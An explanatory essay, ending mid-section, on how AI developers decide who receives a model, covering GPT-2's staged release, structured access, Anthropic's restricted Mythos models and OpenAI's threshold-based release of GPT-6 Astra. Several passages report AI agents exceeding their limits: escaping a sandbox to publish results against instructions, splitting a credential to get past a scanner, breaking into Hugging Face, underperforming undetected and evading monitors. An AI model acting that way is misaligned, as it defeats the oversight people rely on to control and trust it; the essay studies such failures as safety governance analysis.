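# Who receives an AI model and under what conditions: release decisions before deployment and records of human approval

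## Release decisions and who receives a model

A release decision is an AI developer's choice, made before deploying a model, about who may use it, in which version and on what conditions. Developers usually choose general availability, which lets any customer who accepts the ordinary terms use the model. Under a restricted release, only organisations or people the developer has approved may use it. A developer can also set up access tiers that determine which capabilities a user gets and which checks the user must pass. The developer can then offer the same model to the public with some abilities blocked and to a bank's security staff, for example, with fewer blocked.

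Developers restrict models because many of the abilities that concern them are dual use, serving protection as well as attack, or research as well as harm. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps a program's owner repair them and an intruder exploit them to break in. Developers address part of this problem with safeguards, which stop or detect misuse. They train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those flagged as harmful) and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. But safeguards screen requests, often with little information about who sent them, whereas a developer can base a release decision on who is asking for access. Both safeguards and release decisions require the developer to keep some control over the model, and how much it keeps depends on how the model reaches people.

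### Routes to the user

Most people use a model through a chat product, a website or app connected to a model that runs on machines the developer controls. They can do little besides send text and read the replies. The developer sees this traffic and can filter it, change the rules quickly, or close an account.

An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The developer can still monitor the traffic, limit the number of requests and cut a customer off. But there is often another company between the developer and the end user, so the developer also has to care about what that company builds. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on the customers' own examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, treats this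 as a separate and more open level of access.

Large companies may prefer to rent a model from the cloud provider that already runs their other systems. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the developer hands over its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that AWS alone controls. According to AWS's *Data protection* page for Bedrock, developers have no access to those accounts and so cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and answers. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but the developer cannot look for misuse across many requests. *Covered Models*, a policy page for the most capable models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that Anthropic stores traffic because some misuse shows up only over a series of requests.

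In June 2026 Anthropic regained access to Bedrock customers' prompts and answers for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the models only if they let this data pass to Anthropic, which would keep it for 30 days and could have people review it. Customers who had chosen Bedrock because nothing left Amazon's systems were unhappy, and one German user called the condition a deal breaker. By November the arrangement had changed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page now says that AWS itself stores all traffic to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag, and AWS does not pass the stored data to the developer. Anthropic therefore has to trust AWS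 to monitor use. Its ability to have a model shut off has proved more durable. InfoQ also reported that three days after the June launch, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off both models for every user to comply with a US government directive.

Nearly all of this control ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and train it further. A small team can adapt it to a minority language, researchers can probe it for flaws, and a hospital can keep its data on the premises. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither detect this nor take the model back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers but doesn't affect copies on private disks.

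Publishing a model's weights is final in a way that no other release decision is. It also affects models whose weights stay private. In early 2026, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that gap holds, a company that withholds a capability is mostly delaying public access to it.

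### GPT-2, 2019

AI researchers in the 2010s usually shared the models they trained. The debate over release began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote coherent paragraphs, and declined to publish it. OpenAI said it was withholding the model to gain time. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) warned that such models could be used to automate misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing at scale. The company published a much smaller version instead, called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

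OpenAI then began a staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models one at a time and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August (its early posts give slightly lower counts for all three). The full model came out on 5 November 2019, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* Four research institutions could study the larger versions before their public release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes long negotiations over the terms, which took the form of a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface to the model, or both.

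OpenAI considered mixed results from its partners before releasing the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to go ahead. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company had earlier estimated that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. However, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse over nine months.

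The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, with some seeing nothing special in the model and suspecting a bid for media attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether withholding the model was correct but objected to how it was done, especially the hints of danger without supporting evidence.

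It is hard to say who was right, because the quiet nine months fit equally well with the view that caution gave people time to prepare and the view that GPT-2 was never much use to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could watch public forums but not state-backed groups. They also acknowledged that withholding GPT-2 was no longer a real barrier, since OpenAI had described the method and motivated people could rebuild the model. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had done so.

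OpenAI chose its own early partners, and a partner who publishes unflattering results may worry about being left out next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early recipients instead of the developer.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

The debate over GPT-2 was about which information to publish and which to withhold. *Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) argues that this was the wrong question, because no partial release of dual-use know-how can teach users enough to do only good things with it. Its example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users couldn't generate text with the model as released, but they could regain its full capabilities by finding substitute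 code online.

Shevlane's solution is for the developer to let people use a model without giving them its file, which they could copy. This requires two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through software or through procedures such as vetting applicants. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building a copy. GPT-2 does not meet this standard, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could change it.

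OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which let it monitor traffic and block customers who broke its rules. It sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade and those it would judge case by case. Shevlane raised the possibility of giving different kinds of user different levels of access. He called it an uphill struggle to apply any of these controls to software on the user's own computer.

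One objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies with commercial interests. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets people use it without giving them a say in how others use it. If "democratising" AI means making collective decisions about the technology, open release makes those decisions harder to enforce. He suggested that control of access could pass from developers to a regulator or an independent body, and he imagined a central repository whose expert staff would set the terms for many developers' models. His reply depends on somebody creating such a body, which in 2022 was only a suggestion.

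In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman first complained that there was still no standards body to decide what counts as a responsible release. Solaiman, who had been lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and had since moved to Hugging Face, proposed a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (as in a chat product), cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. More open releases make outside research and audits easier but risks harder to control. The scale is a little untidy because "staged" describes a timetable, and a staged release can end at any of the other levels.

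Solaiman separately discusses gating, the selection of who gets access. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or even a download, but people who weren't selected can still get access when researchers share files with colleagues, or users lend passwords or share screens. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted version first and release the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman still thought gating was worthwhile because it makes access harder. She also pointed out that whoever controls access makes the critical decisions, so gating adds to the concentration of power that openness was supposed to reduce.

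Together, the two papers supplied most of the vocabulary for restricted release. Neither established who should decide, or how dangerous a model must be before restriction does more good than harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company selected eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the terms allowed only cybersecurity work.

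The reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs that exploit them. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Given flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since patched, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

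Anthropic did not set out to train these skills. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and note that the same gains make the model better at repairing flaws. It is therefore doubtful that a developer could remove the dangerous skills and sell the rest, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, presents the decision as a choice about who receives the skills, with defenders first. The company's safety policy did not require this decision.

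Software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded the same day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that the caution was probably justified. He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he had looked up the OpenBSD fix and found that the surrounding code was indeed about 27 years old. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a step up over earlier models, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI had little evidence in 2019 for its fears about how people might use GPT-2, which gave readers reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's warning, but Anthropic could point to flaws that software maintainers had already had to fix.

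OpenAI gave everybody a weak version and made most people wait for the strong one, whereas Anthropic gave the full model to a few dozen organisations and did not release the weights publicly. Anthropic restricted access again in November 2026, when it listed Claude Mythos 5.2 as open to approved partners only and Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available.

When a model's release is restricted, someone has to decide who gets it, on what evidence and with what duties, and has to enforce that decision once the model is in use. Approving a user does not settle a second question, which is how to show that a person approved the model's later actions. Mythos Preview found flaws, nearly all of them without a person steering it, and a model that works this way takes many actions that nobody considered when deciding to release it. If one of those actions goes wrong, the organisation that ran the model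 may need to show that a person approved it.

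## From test results to a release decision

Most leading AI developers set down in advance how they will decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated such a document, usually called a frontier safety framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues. A typical framework names a few dangerous abilities and sets capability thresholds, the levels of those abilities that trigger stronger safeguards or a limit on release. The company promises to test new models against the thresholds and act on the results. Most of these promises are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

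OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because the company published its reasoning in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced that the model might have crossed OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, but it released the model with conditions on 3 September.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

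In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits of every severity without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, it is supposed to "halt further development". It had not specified them when it published this version of the framework in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

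### Use inside the company

Employees use a new model before any customer does, and they sometimes give it access to the internet and company systems, so it can do damage before anyone has decided to release it. The 2025 framework partly addresses this risk by covering major AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity.

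Staff use has also exposed failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company first gave to employees for limited use. Someone told the model to post a task's results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which said to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already copied the method. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined it when it ran the program.

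OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity and then restored limited access.

A more serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any system that matches precautions to expected ability has this weakness, because a developer that underestimates a model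 will also monitor it too little.

OpenAI responded by monitoring more of its internal work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

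By November, internal use had become a separate stage in the release process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out rules for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI tests how a model behaves and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions before staff outside the research environment can use it. The company examines alerts from staff use when it considers a public release.

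Containment is still imperfect. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The breach came after the company had strengthened its research environments in August, though this time monitoring detected it. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

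### Testing Astra

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI's two-week training pause afterwards covered some of Astra's training. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra further because, after several days of internal tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test it.

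Under the framework, testers try to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. They use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses requests. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because somebody may later find a better way to use it. Testing starts with automated tests, and scores above or below levels fixed in advance suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. If these tests leave doubt, experts investigate further.

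Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

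On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The examples it published come from browser software and one operating system, whereas the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so the test results alone did not determine the rating. The framework lets OpenAI weigh all the evidence. OpenAI chose the rating with heavier duties, but the same discretion would let it choose the one with lighter duties in another close case.

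### Sign-off and release

OpenAI's staff write two reports for a release decision. The Capabilities Report contains the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards and different deployment conditions.

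The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision. Management appoints the advisory group's members and can act without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. Outside experts may give their opinions if asked, but the framework gives them no veto.

Astra's safeguards had to deal with malicious users and with the model acting on its own. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave a model very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

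The results were more mixed in a simulation of ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. But Astra had also become harder to monitor. It was better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. It could underperform without detection when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks that testers had assigned.

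Deliberate underperformance could not have hidden a higher cyber rating, since Astra already had the highest one. It matters more for alignment tests, because a model that can conceal what it is doing may also be able to pass them without being safe. OpenAI saw such concealment mainly when it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, which is weaker evidence than seeing it unprompted. However, Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, making pre-release tests less reliable.

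OpenAI decided the safeguards were sufficient. Astra became generally available on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI also put monitors on the public version that can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. It warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

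Whether this met the framework's own rule is debatable. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August, but it continued smaller work under stricter controls. It evidently read the rule as allowing development wherever the new safeguards were in place. *Path to Astra* explains what those safeguards must prevent but not how well they must perform. A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, for example, still leaves about one request in twelve unrefused, although OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar criticism of the framework's misuse safeguards, calling the required level of assurance very unclear. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, so it approved its first Critical model while still working out the rules for such models.

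### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

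OpenAI's reason concerned how the model behaved, whereas the framework's thresholds measure what a model can do. A model whose abilities are no more dangerous than those of one already on sale can therefore still fail. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI later described GPT-6.1 Astra as one of several models it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which sounds more like a delay. In practice, OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but the company already had a strong model on the market and a successor on the way, so withholding this model cost it less than withholding one it had no substitute for.

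Restricted release lies between general availability and no release. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. The same test results can thus lead to different release decisions, depending on the safeguards and the customer.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to have the firmest rule about when to stop. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, matched levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.)

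On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change and argues against keeping such commitments when other developers have not accepted similar ones. It also argues that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. The first argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a fixed promise to stop also gave outsiders a simple way to check whether Anthropic was keeping its word, and the new policy relies more on Anthropic's explanation of its own judgement.

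That explanation comes mainly in Risk Reports, which the policy now requires alongside a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, 8 July) includes procedures for publishing the reports and for outside review. According to Anthropic, since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. This gives the trust some influence over the evidence, but not a vote on each release.

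OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Both companies' rules therefore depend partly on what the rest of the industry does.

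The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body reviews the safety case before external launch. Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a future goal.

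### Evidence from outside

All three companies write their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them, so outside tests are an important check. Outside testers need special access to do them well, because the public version of a model may refuse a hacking task that the model can do.

OpenAI's framework lets the company decide when to involve outside testers. If OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing, it works with independent evaluators "when available and feasible", and it may also ask outsiders to attack the safeguards. Outside tests of a model as capable as Astra carry their own risk, and OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to the organisations running the riskier tests.

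The UK's AI Security Institute was one of Astra's outside testers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the analyst firm Futurum Group's account of the model's system card, reports that the institute found Astra acted outside its assigned task in a minority of cases, even when the limits were explicit. Some of these actions were simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI's own honeypot test had found no attempts to attack the surrounding infrastructure. The two tests measured different things, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable an impression of the model.

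Outsiders are starting to get closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace and rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

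METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already shown what evaluators can learn about another company with deeper access. On 20 October it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

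## Public and restricted versions of one model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because it did not yet have safeguards it trusted to prevent misuse. In the month before the June launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

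Mythos comes in more than one configuration. At launch, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for its security partners. It planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. Each group needs help only in its own field, so a vaccine researcher doesn't need help with browser exploits.

### From request to answer

Fable's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some work on building frontier language models, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers).

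For cybersecurity, Anthropic checks each exchange in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards), and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because widespread abuse would depend on them.

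A blocked request usually goes to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of being refused. Anthropic's apps make this switch and tell the user about it. Software that calls Fable through the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has turned on the same fallback.

The fallback is only as safe as Opus 4.8, the weaker model that handles the requests. Opus 4.8 was already available to the public, so an attacker whose request ends up there gains nothing new. But its safeguards are looser than Fable 5's. In an Anthropic test using a series of short offensive tasks, an automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent of them and Fable 5 only 5 per cent. The arrangement therefore depends on Opus 4.8 being much worse than Fable 5 at serious attacks.

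### Four categories of cyber request

When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list has four categories, ordered roughly by how much more an activity helps attackers than defenders.

Prohibited use includes writing ransomware or spyware, phishing to deliver malware, hiding from antivirus software, moving stolen data off its owner's machines, and sabotaging power or water systems. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of these things, but blocks them all because the potential harm is so great.

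High-risk dual use covers work that many security professionals do daily, including penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission), writing exploits, moving from one compromised machine to the next, escaping from a virtual machine, and assessing the security of factory controls or payment networks. An authorised tester and a criminal may send the same request, so Fable 5 blocks this work for everyone. Anthropic expects to keep the block until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

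Low-risk dual-use work tends to help defenders more than attackers. Examples are scanning internet-facing systems, collecting public information about a network, testing encryption protocols, and finding flaws that other models or tools could already find. Anthropic expects many requests for such work to get through but still blocks a large fraction of them.

Benign use includes debugging, secure coding, installing patches, reading logs, responding to an intrusion, analysing how malware works, and studying for a security certification. Blocking any of these is probably a mistake. The scheme doesn't cover some related subjects, such as ordinary fraud and cheating in video games, though other classifiers cover some of them.

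Searching for software flaws was the hardest activity to classify. The July rules treated it as high-risk if other widely available models could not find the flaw, and low-risk otherwise. This is a sensible test of what Fable adds, but it is awkward to apply to a request because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is before finding it. The classification also changes when a competitor releases a model that can find the flaw.

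In September Anthropic adopted a simpler rule for Fable 5.1. The public version may look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which most users receive. Defenders usually have the source code for their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The rule also prevents some researchers with innocent reasons for examining compiled programs from using the public version to find flaws in them. It separates attackers from defenders less well for open-source software, because attackers can read that source code too.

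### What Fable withholds

Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. Fable's classifiers were triggered so consistently during tests (in 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, for example) that the company expected it to perform about as well as its fallback model, Opus 4.8. Comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 therefore gives a fair idea of how much cyber capability is withheld from the public.

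| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws, out of 250 attempts | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap between the two versions is very large for writing exploits and small for reproducing known flaws. This suits Anthropic's purpose, because an attacker needs a working exploit while a defender can often repair a flaw without one. The comparison assumes that nobody is trying to evade the classifiers. On ExploitBench, the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, so Fable could do some work before they blocked it.

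The gap between Mythos and Fable in exploit writing widened with version 5.1, released on 1 September. Mythos 5.1 wrote working Firefox exploits in 245 of 250 attempts (98 per cent), while Fable 5.1 still passed blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Keeping Opus 4.8 as the fallback was more cautious than switching to Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5, which on its own scored 52.4 per cent on the same test.

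Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocked cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, but blocked biology requests now went to Opus 5. In a test called CVE Rediscovery, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published flaws. Opus 5.5, a more recent Opus model, found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards switched off.

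Most other work shows little or no difference between the two versions. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. On protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, again tested without safeguards, scored 82.6 per cent. The extra ability Anthropic reserves for Mythos users is therefore modest on some tests, compared with its next model down. A Fable user loses more on a blocked request, because the fallback is an older model with its own safeguards.

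All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without approval for direct access to the model. Claude Security scans a company's code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. It limits what people can do with the model instead of checking each person's credentials, which is a reasonable compromise for a company that only wants to repair its own software.

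### The safety margin

A classifier will misjudge some requests that fall close to the line it draws between harmless and harmful. Anthropic deliberately moves this line towards the harmless side, so the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless. These requests make up the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that users would find this frustrating.

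The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a classifier screens a million user requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. A moderate setting catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A strict setting catches 99.9 per cent and wrongly blocks 15 per cent.

| Users and setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
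|---|---|---|---|
| Public, moderate | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |
| Public, strict | 999 | 1 | 149,850 |
| Verified, loose | 9 | 1 | about 5,000 |

For the public, the strict setting stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 99,900 more harmless ones, or 11,100 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be justified if a missed request might lead to an attack on a hospital, but probably not if the worst result would be a clumsy piece of malware.

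Suppose Anthropic has checked the identity and work of a second group of users, and only 1 in 100,000 of their requests is harmful, or 10 in a million. For every million requests, moving this group from the moderate to the strict setting would stop, on average, less than a tenth of one additional harmful request and block about 100,000 more harmless ones. That is roughly 1.1 million harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped, a hundred times the ratio for the first group, because harmful requests are a hundred times rarer.

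As the last row of the table shows, the developer could instead use a loose setting for the verified group. This setting would catch only 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly block 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, missing one harmful request in every million requests from the group. The strict setting misses the same number per million from the public but blocks about 30 times as many harmless requests.

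This arithmetic counts single requests, but attackers try again after a block. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, that chance would be about 10 per cent. A wide margin therefore matters more against persistent attackers than a count of single requests suggests. The example also treats every harmful request as equally bad, even though someone who steals a verified account gets a stronger tool. On the other hand, security professionals ask many more questions that look dangerous, so a strict classifier would wrongly block them more often than it would the general public.

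### How the margin shrank

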